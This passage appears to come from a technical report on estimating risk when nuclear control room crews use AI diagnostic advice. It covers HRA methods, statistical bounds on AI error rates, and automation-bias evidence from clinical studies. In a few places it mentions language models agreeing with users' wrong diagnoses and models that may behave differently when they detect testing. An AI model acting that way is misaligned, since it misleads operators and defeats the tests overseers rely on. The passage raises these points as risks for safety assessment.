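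Lehner and colleagues conclude that considering the advice is counterproductive unless the user can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong. A user without this ability should either always follow the advice or always ignore it. In a second version, the user follows 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice, and the pair are right 66 per cent of the time. This modest discernment doubles the tolerable error rate under the break-even condition, from 20 to about 41 per cent. With more discernment, even an aid less accurate than the user can help. If the aid is right only 55 per cent of the time but the user follows 90 per cent of its right advice and 10 per cent of its wrong advice, the pair are right 68 per cent of the time.

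Users can also be discerning about their own chances of success. If their predictions are right 70 per cent of the time, and they consult the original aid only when they expect to fail, the result is 74 per cent. This assumes that deciding whether to consult the aid takes no time.

Lehner and colleagues argue that an assessor should assume no discernment unless there are strong reasons to believe in it. They reason that discernment would require the less accurate problem solver to judge the more accurate one before working on the problem. This argument is weaker in a control room where the crew are right 99 per cent of the time and the AI less often, but it applies fully where the crew often fail and the AI does better, which is where a utility would most want to buy a system.

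The example also shows that the assumption of total over-trust leaves out its effect on a. Over-trust raises b to 1, but it also lowers a to zero, because the user never overrides right advice. Such a user would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the undiscerning user who overrides half the advice. An assessor who combines b = 1 with a = 0.3 gets an error rate of 51 per cent, for a user who accepts all the wrong advice and overrides half of the right advice. That is a valid upper limit, but nobody behaves like that. The difference should be small for licensed crews, who will usually reach the right diagnosis even when they override right advice.

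Lehner and colleagues do not offer their model as a realistic description of people using an aid, and they invented its percentages. They understate the effect of errors that the user and the aid share. They report that the pair's success falls only slightly, to 67 per cent, if the user gets right only problems that the aid also gets right. But that calculation puts the user's success rate after overriding the aid at 60 per cent, instead of 40. If the rate is 60 per cent in both versions, the pair's success falls from 74 to 67 per cent.

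### SPAR-H

The formula for E needs values for a and b, which in a PSA would come from an HRA method. SPAR-H begins with two fixed error rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Under the NRC's guidance, the analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the PSFs, and applies the corresponding multipliers to the fixed rates. The analyst then adjusts the result for dependence on earlier errors and checks it against a minimum. In the Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H*, Hildebrandt suggests two more multipliers, one for the reliability of the AI and one for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability.

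A reliability multiplier would hide the difference between a and b. With h = 0.01 and a = 0.005, E is about 0.01 if the AI errs 0.5 per cent of the time and the crew follow it blindly, or if it errs 1 per cent of the time and the crew recover from half its errors. E is also 0.01 if the crew never look at the screen. The multiplier would be 1 in all three cases, even though half of the failures in the first two come from wrong advice and better checking could prevent some of them.

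The model should also add the effect of wrong advice to the base failure rate rather than multiply the rate, because wrong advice causes failures on top of those the crew would have had anyway. If q is 0.5 per cent and b is 1, it adds 0.005 to the failure probability for any task. That is five times the base rate for an action but only a twentieth of the rate for a diagnosis that crews miss one time in ten, so no single multiplier can represent both.

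The trust multiplier has a different fault. Its effect on E depends on how often the advice is wrong, because too much trust raises b and too little raises a. Bye distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, which belongs to the user. A user can trust a system that gives wrong answers, or distrust one that is always right.

An assessor can avoid these problems by leaving q in the event tree and using SPAR-H twice, once assuming the advice is right and once assuming it is wrong. In the example, a multiplier of 0.5 on the diagnosis rate gives a = 0.005, and a multiplier of 100 gives b = 1. The assessor should not then add a PSF for reliability. The Nuclear AI Wiki's summary of the fifth report lists both "AI system reliability" and "AI recommendation correctness" among the new PSFs, and using both would probably count the same thing twice.

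Hildebrandt's more serious objection to SPAR-H concerns sequences of actions. The method has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. With an AI, the chance of an error depends on whether the previous action was correct, whether the advice was correct and how the operator responded to it. SPAR-H has no rule for three conditions at once, and Hildebrandt warns that simplifying them away may not be conservative. An event tree can represent them with an extra branch point for the previous action, but the analyst then has to find a failure probability for each path without guidance from SPAR-H.

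### IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA lets the analyst represent the effects of advice in more places. Xing and colleagues divide a task among five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates the probability that each relevant function fails and combines these estimates into P<sub>c</sub>, the probability of failure with adequate time. P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The overall error probability is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

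The time term in IDHEAS-ECA, P<sub>t</sub>, suits cases where a crew overrides wrong advice and then has to start again. The crew may reason well and still fail because of the lost time. Lehner and colleagues had to represent this by lowering the user's accuracy from 60 to 40 per cent, whereas an analyst using IDHEAS-ECA could time crews in a simulator and calculate P<sub>t</sub>.

Xing and colleagues also used a database of human errors to derive the method's numbers for bad information. If key information is misleading or inaccurate, the base probability of failure is 0.3 each for understanding and decision-making. A task that needs both would fail with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The analyst then applies weights for other conditions. A procedure that does not tell the crew to seek confirmation when data may mislead has a weight of 30 for both functions. Multiplying 0.3 by 30 gives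 more than 1, so the analyst would have to treat failure as certain.

Analysts have to judge how far these values apply to AI advice. One analyst might class a wrong diagnosis as misleading information, which has a value of 0.3. Another could reasonably class it as a conflict in key information, which has a value of 0.05, because the crew still have their instruments. The choice changes b by a factor of six before any weights are applied, and Xing and colleagues give no guidance on AI advice that would settle it.

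The method sets a minimum probability of 0.001 for a failure of understanding and the same for a failure of decision-making. For a diagnosis that needs both, *a* therefore cannot be lower than about 0.002. If the unaided crew are already at that level, the method cannot show a benefit from any advisory system.

In the Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA*, Hildebrandt adds two failures to automation bias and alert fatigue. Mode confusion, in which the operator misunderstands what the AI is doing or how confident it is, falls under the function "understanding". Failure to resolve a disagreement with the AI falls under "teamwork", which Hildebrandt considers the most natural place to extend the method, with the AI as a member of the crew.

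The last step is based on a misreading of Xing and colleagues, who restrict their fifth function to coordination between separate teams, such as the control room crew and operators elsewhere in the plant. They place interaction within a crew under the other four functions, so an AI that acts as a crew member belongs under those four too. The wiki page also cites the wrong document, NUREG-2199, in which the NRC describes a related method for internal events while a plant is at power.

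Placing automation bias only under decision-making is also too narrow. It can cause a failure of understanding, as when a crew accepts the wrong cause of an alarm, or a failure of detection, as when a crew stops watching the radiation monitors. An analyst who looked for over-trust only in decisions would miss the omission errors.

Even so, IDHEAS-ECA is probably a better basis than SPAR-H for a detailed estimate of a and b. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC has begun to use it and is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing accident-initiating events and degraded plant conditions.

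### ATHEANA

ATHEANA starts from the observation, set out in the NRC's user's guide, that highly trained crews cause serious accidents when an unfamiliar situation makes the wrong action look right, and rarely through random slips. The analyst first describes the nominal scenario, the way the event would normally unfold. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in procedures, training and habits, and finally for plausible deviations from the nominal scenario that would turn those weaknesses into errors.

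For a tube rupture, the nominal scenario has clear radiation alarms. In a deviation, a key radiation monitor might be out of service, leaving the crew with only falling pressure and an odd water level to interpret. Crews tend to interpret unclear signs as something they have seen recently, often or in a similar form, and a simulator exercise that runs the same way every time can make them permanently expect the same event. If the AI names the cause the crew already expected, they have little reason to look further. In the Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA*, Hildebrandt would therefore ask what plant conditions could make the AI wrong, how its advice would fit with what operators expect, and what would lead them to follow it.

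The arithmetic behind this approach closely matches the formula for E. An analyst estimates how often an error-forcing context arises and how likely the crew are to err in it. If the context is convincing wrong advice, the product of the two is q × b. Hildebrandt describes the method as at most semi-quantitative, but the user's guide includes a procedure for estimating human error probabilities.

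The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the method defined an error-forcing context as a situation in which error is likely, but elsewhere allowed for contexts too weak to make an error more likely. An analyst would introduce the same inconsistency by calling all wrong advice an error-forcing context, including suggestions that any operator would dismiss.

### Whether the existing methods are enough

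Hildebrandt wants to extend all three methods for AI advice, but Bye doubts that this is necessary. Bye argues that people's role in relation to the technology matters for HRA, but the way engineers implemented it does not. An operator who relies on an automatic diagnosis faces much the same task whether it comes from a set of rules or a neural network. Bye accepts, however, that digital control systems and automation can create new failure modes, which analysts must take into account.

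Xing and colleagues give this view some support. They call their method "technology neutral", and it already includes values for crews with misleading information. For a single decision, a human reliability analysis (HRA) method has to supply only a and b in the formula for E, and these are ordinary human error probabilities in two defined situations. The new number, q, describes the machine, so no HRA method should have to supply it. Bye seems right on this point, and a screening assessment can go ahead without waiting for new methods.

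Hildebrandt's case is stronger where the advice depends on what the crew have already said or done. The four-path tree assumes that the AI gives advice and the crew then respond. With a language model, an operator can type in a suspected cause and ask whether it fits, and models tend to agree with their users. If the suspected cause is wrong, the crew's mistake precedes the advice and makes wrong advice more likely. The assessor therefore needs a higher value of q for crews who start with the wrong diagnosis than for those who start with the right one. A conventional diagnostic display that takes no input from the operator cannot fail this way. A utility could keep the four-path tree valid by preventing operators from suggesting a diagnosis to the system.

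## Choosing a pessimistic value for the AI error rate

An assessor has to enter a value for q, the AI error rate, even when the advice has no failure record. The crudest values need no data, but an assessment that uses them rarely shows a benefit from the system. Lower values need evidence, mostly from tests, and the tests have to resemble the situations in which the crew will use the advice.

### Assuming that the advice fails

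Giving the advice no credit is different from assuming that it fails. An assessor who gives no credit leaves the system out of the calculation, so the crew fail at the unaided rate, h. This ignores any benefit from the advice and any harm when it is wrong. An assessor who assumes failure sets q = 1, so the crew always receive wrong or missing advice and fail at the rate b.

IMDRF (2025), an international forum of medical device regulators, finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the other factors that lead to harm. The Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, gives the example of software that displays the wrong medication. Whether this harms the patient depends on whether anyone notices the mistake and how well the patient tolerates the wrong dose. In a control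 room, the chance that nobody notices in time is part of b.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of malfunction wherever a malfunction could lead to a hazard. Some auditors took this to apply to every risk estimate, which made the risk of most standalone software look unacceptable. A 2015 amendment limited the assumption to safety classification, which affects how rigorously a manufacturer must develop the software. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the standards group's discussions, says the assumption was only ever meant for classification.

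Manufacturers may use more realistic probabilities when they estimate risks. The Johner Institute argues that ISO 14971, the general standard for managing device risks, even requires them to estimate probabilities. A separate clause of ISO's guidance on that standard (ISO, 2020) covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

An assessor of control room advice can also separate classification from risk estimation. Setting q = 1 is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a use needs, because it shows the worst the advice could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly has manufacturers judge the harm from a software failure before they count any risk controls. But q = 1 cannot support a comparison with the unaided crew, because any system whose wrong advice does harm would fail that comparison.

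### Capping the credit

A cap is a limit on how reliable an assessor may assume a system to be, however good its test results are. The process industries have a rough precedent in layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical failure probabilities of 0.01 for a control loop, 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm.

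Wen counts conventional control systems as a type of AI, so the 0.01 is not evidence about language models. An assessor could still assume an error rate no lower than 0.1, arguing that a new kind of software deserves no more credit than a person answering an alarm. But by the break-even condition, if crews follow all of the wrong advice from a system with q = 0.1, it can help only those who fail more than 10 per cent of the time unaided. If they recover from half of the wrong advice, the threshold is 5 per cent. Both figures assume that crews never fail when the advice is right.

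When Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, regulators accepted a weaker claim about its protection software than the one first sought. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the software in the primary protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the wider safety case found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. Later tests supported the revised figure with high confidence. For an advisory system, the equivalent backup would be the crew's own instruments and procedures, which the assessor would have to show are good enough.

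A cap limits the reliability an assessor can claim but does not change the system's true error rate. If the advice is wrong 30 per cent of the time, entering 0.1 is optimistic. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the true error rate is no higher than the cap. For a cap of 0.1, about 30 representative test cases without an error are enough.

### Upper limits from tests

That figure of 30 comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is q, the probability of no errors in n independent test cases is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, so with any higher rate, an error-free test would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit equals 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or approximately 3/n, which gives 1 per cent for 300 cases without an error.

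If the system makes any errors, the assessor uses the exact binomial limit, which is the value of q at which that many errors or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For k errors in n cases, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). Six errors in 600 cases, an observed rate of 1 per cent, give a limit of about 2 per cent. To show a limit of 1 per cent, the assessor needs about 300 cases with no errors, 473 with one error or 628 with two.

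The number of cases needed depends on how well the crew do unaided. In the earlier example of a crew who fail 1 per cent of the time alone, the tolerable AI error rate under total over-trust was about 0.5 per cent. Showing that the AI meets this limit takes about 600 cases without an error. A team could write that many cases for a language model, but running them all in a full simulator with a crew would be much harder.

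When a system fails a test, developers are tempted to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) builds on that result. The temptation is stronger with a language model because a developer can keep rewording its instructions until it passes. By then the developer has fitted the system to the test cases, so the limit no longer applies to new cases.

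### Conservative Bayesian inference

The binomial limit ignores anything the assessor knew before the test, such as how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, which the assessor updates with the test results. But few experts can justify a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a mathematically convenient one adds assumptions nobody has defended. Those assumptions can dominate the conclusion when a test produces few or no failures.

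In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. The analyst then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst answer.

Bishop and colleagues work through a simple case. An expert is 90 per cent confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005, and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly 0.0005 and the other 10 per cent at 1, certain failure. The expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.10045. In general, a doubt of x about a claim of y gives

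x + y − xy

The expert's doubt about a claim usually matters far more than the claim itself. To use an error rate of 0.001, the expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.0001. Some engineers argue informally that high confidence in a strong claim makes a weaker claim certain, and this result shows how high that confidence has to be.

Tests improve matters quickly. One success is enough to rule out a system that always fails, so the worst prior has to put the doubtful 10 per cent somewhere else. After ten successes, the worst place is a failure probability of about 0.095, because a system that fails about one time in ten could have got through ten tests by luck. Bishop and colleagues calculate the value that the expert can safely use after each number of successes:

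| Demands without a failure | Expert 90% confident at the start | Expert 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

The value never falls below 0.0005, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. It could fall lower if the expert also gave some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program, but not for a language model.

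An assessor can use these expected values directly as q. The error rate with the system is E = a + q(b − a), so when a and b are fixed, the expected value of E depends only on the expected value of q. Other calculations need a different worst prior. For example, Bishop and colleagues warn against using the same value to calculate the chance that a system survives many demands in a row.

### What failures do to the result

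Language models make errors in tests, and the beliefs in Bishop and colleagues' example are too weak to support a useful estimate after even one error. An expert who is 90 per cent confident that the error rate is below some value has not excluded a rate of zero. If the worst prior puts that 90 per cent at zero, a single failure rules it out and leaves only the 10 per cent assigned to higher rates. Salako and Muhammad prove that the guaranteed probability of correct operation in future is then zero, however many successes were also observed. They reject the complaint that this result is too conservative, because it follows from how little the assessor was willing to state.

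The assessor can avoid this by also arguing that the error rate is no lower than some floor, which the formula from Zhao and colleagues includes. Suppose an assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that q is at most 1 per cent, and the system then makes 6 errors in 600 cases. With a floor of 0.5 per cent, the formula gives about 95 per cent confidence that q is at most 2 per cent. With a floor of 0.1 per cent, the confidence drops to about 1 per cent. A system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would almost never make 6 errors in 600 cases, so under the worst prior the errors are evidence that q is above 2 per cent.

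Few assessors could defend such a precise floor. For error rates of around 1 per cent, where it is practical to run a few hundred test cases, the binomial limit is simpler and easier to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is more useful when there are few tests, none has produced a failure, and the assessor has strong evidence from other sources.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much a conclusion can depend on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim that a system has about a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and look for the matching prior that is least favourable to the claim. In one such case, the claim needs 46,861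 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 respectively. Most of the apparent strength of the original evidence came from assumptions about how probability was spread within each range.

A later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), examines how the detail in failure records affects the assessment of a driverless car's safety monitor, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some records show only that a failure occurred, and an analyst might pool the two types of failure. Pooling makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure it can make confidence in the system look much easier to restore than it is. In one comparison, keeping the types separate required about a thousand times as much further testing to restore 95 per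 cent confidence, and with weaker starting beliefs no amount of testing was enough.

If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split between them and using the worst. For an advisory system, the equivalent types are wrong diagnoses and missing warnings. The test record should still distinguish the two, because crews may recover from one more often than from the other.

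### Why a test score is not yet a bound

A limit calculated from a test applies to real use only if the test cases represent real demands and are independent of one another, the system stays the same, and the graders catch every error. An assessor can explicitly allow for most departures from these conditions. The example is again a system that made 6 errors in 600 cases, a score of 99 per cent.

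Suppose that 540 of the cases were routine, with 1 error, and 60 were difficult, with 5 errors. The overall error rate is 1 per cent, but the rate on difficult cases is over 8 per cent. The assessor should calculate a separate limit for each group and weight the limits by the demand profile. If each is a 97.5 per cent limit, the assessor can be at least 95 per cent confident that both hold. These limits are about 1 per cent for routine cases and 18 per cent for difficult ones. If half the demands in service are difficult, q rises from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent.

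This works only for differences the assessor has thought to look for. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour, which limits what testing can achieve. Without a specification, it is hard to know which groups of cases matter. The assessor could start with the list of situations in which wrong advice would look right.

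If the test leaves out a situation, q should be 1 for that situation's share of the demands. For instance, the licensing examination that Hwang and colleagues used left out emergency operating procedures. For advice on those procedures, all of the demands are untested, so the score is no basis for setting q below 1.

#### Repeated answers and related cases

Bye notes that developers can, to an extent, validate a conventional machine learning algorithm to give the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The assessor should therefore run each case several times, but should not count every run as a new trial. Three hundred cases run five times each without an error still give a limit of 1 per cent, rather than the 0.2 per cent that counting every run would give. If any run produces an error, the cautious choice is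 to count the case as a failure.

Related test questions cause a similar problem. If a team makes 600 questions by varying 20 scenarios, one misleading instrument reading could make the model fail all 30 versions of a scenario. The simplest correction is to count 20 trials instead of 600. If the model makes no errors, this raises the upper limit on its error rate from 0.5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

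Salako and Zhao offer a less drastic approach in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), which derives conservative limits without assuming that tests are independent. Dropping that assumption can have a large effect. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, further successes at first raise confidence in the system but eventually lower it, because a very long run without failure may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

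#### Updates

An update can change answers that the system used to get right, so the value of q applies only to the model version and reference material recorded in the scope, and to the instructions used in the test. The FDA expects device manufacturers to keep a comparable record, with the date and number of each tested version and a description of what changed. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates or changes of environment. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in service, because every possible change in its behaviour would have to be safe.

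After an update, the old value of q has no support until the assessor either repeats the whole test or measures the share of cases that have gone from right to wrong. The new error rate cannot exceed the old one plus that share. If the assessor runs both versions on 300 new cases that match the demand profile and no answer goes from right to wrong, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share is 1 per cent, and the assessor adds one percentage point to the old value of q.

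#### Graders who miss errors

Bishop and colleagues assume a perfect oracle, meaning that the checker never misses a failure. Graders of AI advice will miss some, since the most dangerous answers are the plausible ones. If they miss a share m of the errors, the assessor should divide the measured rate by 1 − m. A limit of 2 per cent becomes 2.5 per cent if graders miss a fifth of the errors, and 4 per cent if they miss half.

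The assessor can estimate m, the fraction of errors that graders miss, by planting known errors among the answers. If the graders find all of 60 planted errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on m is about 5 per cent. The planted errors have to be as convincing as real ones, or the estimate will be too low. A second language model is a risky choice of grader, especially if it shares a base model with the system under test, because the two then tend to make the same mistakes.

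Records from real use can also be hard to grade. Salako and Muhammad explain that if a monitor brakes a car and nothing bad happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. Similarly, if a crew follows advice to isolate a steam generator, it may be unclear afterwards whether the advice was right.

#### Putting the allowances together

Suppose the system with the 99 per cent score needs all these allowances, and that its 600 cases are independent.

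| Step | Value of q |
|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 1% |
| Binomial upper limit | 2% |
| Half of the demands are difficult | 9.7% |
| One percentage point for an update | 10.7% |
| Graders may miss 5% of errors | 11.3% |
| The test leaves out 2% of demands | 13% |

The value entered is 13 times the observed error rate, and most of the increase comes from the difficult cases. A developer who wants to lower the value should test more difficult cases, since another thousand routine questions would hardly change it. The table combines three limits, for the test groups, the update and the graders. Each has 95 per cent confidence, so the joint confidence could be as low as 85 per cent. An assessor who wants 95 per cent overall has to use a higher confidence level for each limit.

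Testing cannot settle some doubts, such as whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, or whether the assessor has misjudged the demand profile. Bishop and colleagues' formula gives a crude allowance for these. With a 5 per cent doubt that the test is valid at all, an error rate of 13 per cent becomes 0.05 + 0.13 − 0.0065, or about 17 per cent. The 5 per cent is a judgement, so the result is a pessimistic value rather than a bound.

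### Ninety-four per cent and one in a million

Bye contrasts 94 per cent correct answers with failure rates of around one in a million. By these standards, the 94 per cent figure does not justify even 6 per cent as a safe estimate of q. Even if it were accurate, the comparison would need care, because the share of wrong answers is a probability per question, while a plant's failure rate also depends on how often the question arises and what happens after a wrong answer. Suppose an event occurs once in a hundred years at a plant and the advice is wrong 6 per cent of the time. If the crew always follow the advice and nothing else prevents the accident, the advice leads to an accident 6 times in 10,000 years. If the crew recover from nine out of ten wrong answers, the figure is 6 in 100,000 years. If there is also an independent safeguard that fails once in a hundred times, it is 6 in 10 million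 years, which is below one in a million per year.

Individual safeguards in nuclear plants often fail far more often than once in a million demands. The claim for the Sizewell B protection software was one failure in 1,000 demands, and SPAR-H starts from one error in 100 for a crew's diagnosis. Plants reach very low accident rates by combining safeguards that do not fail together.

Bye's comparison is therefore fair when the AI acts on the plant directly, or when the crew have no time or independent information to check it. In those cases b is close to 1, and an operator's approval adds little protection. The comparison is too pessimistic when the crew can really check the AI's advice and there are other safeguards in case they miss an error. Bye allows that where an AI works alongside traditional systems, the safety claim may rest on those systems instead.

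Relying on other systems to support the claim can show that the risk is acceptable, but not that the advice helps. If the advice is actually wrong 6 per cent of the time and crews never fail when it is right, then it helps crews who follow it blindly only if their unaided error rate is above 6 per cent. For crews who recover from nine out of ten wrong answers, the threshold is 0.6 per cent.

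## Choosing a pessimistic value for over-trust

The error rate under wrong advice, b, is simple to define, but researchers rarely report it. To measure it, they would give people wrong advice, let them decide, and divide the failures by the number of times the advice was wrong. Many experiments, mostly in medicine, come close to this, but their headline figures usually measure something else. An assessor can convert some of these figures to b, but using the others as they are could understate over-trust by a factor of ten or more.

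### What studies report instead of b

Many medical studies count negative consultations, in which a person answers correctly alone, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Stein puts the rate at 6 to 11 per cent across controlled studies of clinical decision support. Whether this rate supports a low b depends on what the researchers divided the count by.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After at least two weeks, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 cases, the expert's first answer was correct, but their second answer and the AI's were both wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divided 38 by all 560 assisted estimates to get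 a rate of 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the expert was wrong from the start or the AI was right, so the rate is not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned, though it is sometimes read that way. If the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images, the experts received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 cases make up 27 per cent of those. In some of the 38 cases, the expert might have changed their answer without any advice, since they were estimating afresh after a long gap.

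A trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found that pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. This figure is low mostly because the denominator includes all observations, and the AI was usually right. If the AI was wrong in 1 per cent of the observations, those 12 are 23 per cent of its errors.

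Counts of overturned answers also leave out people who were already wrong and stayed wrong after wrong advice. These cases are failures in a PSA, so b has to include them.

Other studies report a fall in average accuracy, which mixes the effects of right and wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was wrong 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the control group, whose advice was error-free. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the error rate on the altered ones was about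 38 per cent, so b was about 0.38. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model. If the rest erred at the control group's rate, b among those who consulted it was about 0.5.

A relative risk is the hardest to use. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If doctors err 40 per cent of the time alone, this makes b about 0.5. For a crew who err 1 per cent of the time alone, the same ratio makes b 0.0126, which would mean that the crew recover from almost 99 per cent of wrong advice, and nothing in the medical data supports that.

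Rates of following wrong advice are closer to what the assessment needs, because they count only cases where the advice was wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI help or with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The rate was 30 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the top-ranked one 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

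These rates measure P(follow) in the four-path tree, so they are only lower bounds on b. The comparison between formats is unreliable because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these were not always the same cases across formats.

### What the experiments found

Some of the earliest evidence comes from cockpit simulator experiments by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Stein reviews. Pilots followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted both their own earlier assessments and other evidence in front of them. Pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so in the simulator. An assessor therefore cannot set b by asking operators how they would respond.

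Stein also describes a study in which residents, doctors in specialist training, read electrocardiograms. Their accuracy was 57 per cent without computer help and 48 per cent when researchers gave them deliberately false computer readings, which makes b 0.52. However, the residents were wrong 43 per cent of the time without the computer, so the false readings raised their error rate by only nine percentage points.

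A larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, tested clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time unaided, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when it explained its predictions. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations reduced that loss to 9.1 points, but the reduction could be due to chance. Clinicians erred 38 per cent of the time with the biased model. The value of b equals this rate if all the biased predictions were wrong, and is higher if some were right.

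Dratsch and colleagues found far more over-trust among 27 radiologists who read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the correct category 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8 per cent and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. The values of b are therefore 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time.

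A finding from ordinary practice is less alarming, but the value it gives for b depends heavily on the definition of failure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. So b is 0.25 if failure means accepting the label, and 0.10 if it means treating the patient for a condition they do not have. A PSA usually needs the second kind of definition, because what matters is whether the plant ends up without a safety function.

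The most useful recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), reports enough counts to calculate b directly. In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, for 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

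| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician wrong before seeing the advice | 171 | 44 |
| Physician wrong afterwards | 67 | 61 |
| Final error rate | 0.10 (a) | 0.66 (b) |

The advice helped overall, cutting the error rate from 29 to 17 per cent, but when it was wrong, the physicians failed two times out of three. Chanda and colleagues report a much more favourable headline rate, with physicians resisting wrong advice 64.6 per cent of the time, but that rate covers only the 48 decisions where the physician had started out right.

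### From the clinic to the control room

The dermatology questions that the model got wrong were also hard for the physicians, who had already got 44 of the 92 wrong. So b includes some errors that the advice did not cause. This matters when an assessor borrows a value, because licensed crews working alone probably make far fewer errors than the participants in most of these experiments.

The value of b depends heavily on how the ECG study's results are applied to a different group. The residents' error rate in that study rose from 43 to 52 per cent. For a crew who err 1 per cent of the time unaided, copying the residents' higher error rate gives b = 0.52, adding the nine-point rise gives 0.10, and multiplying by the ratio of 52 to 43 gives 0.012. The highest of these values is more than forty times the lowest.

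A better approach is to ask what wrong advice does to people who would otherwise have been right. Let s be the share of those people who fail because of it. Then

b = h + (1 − h)s

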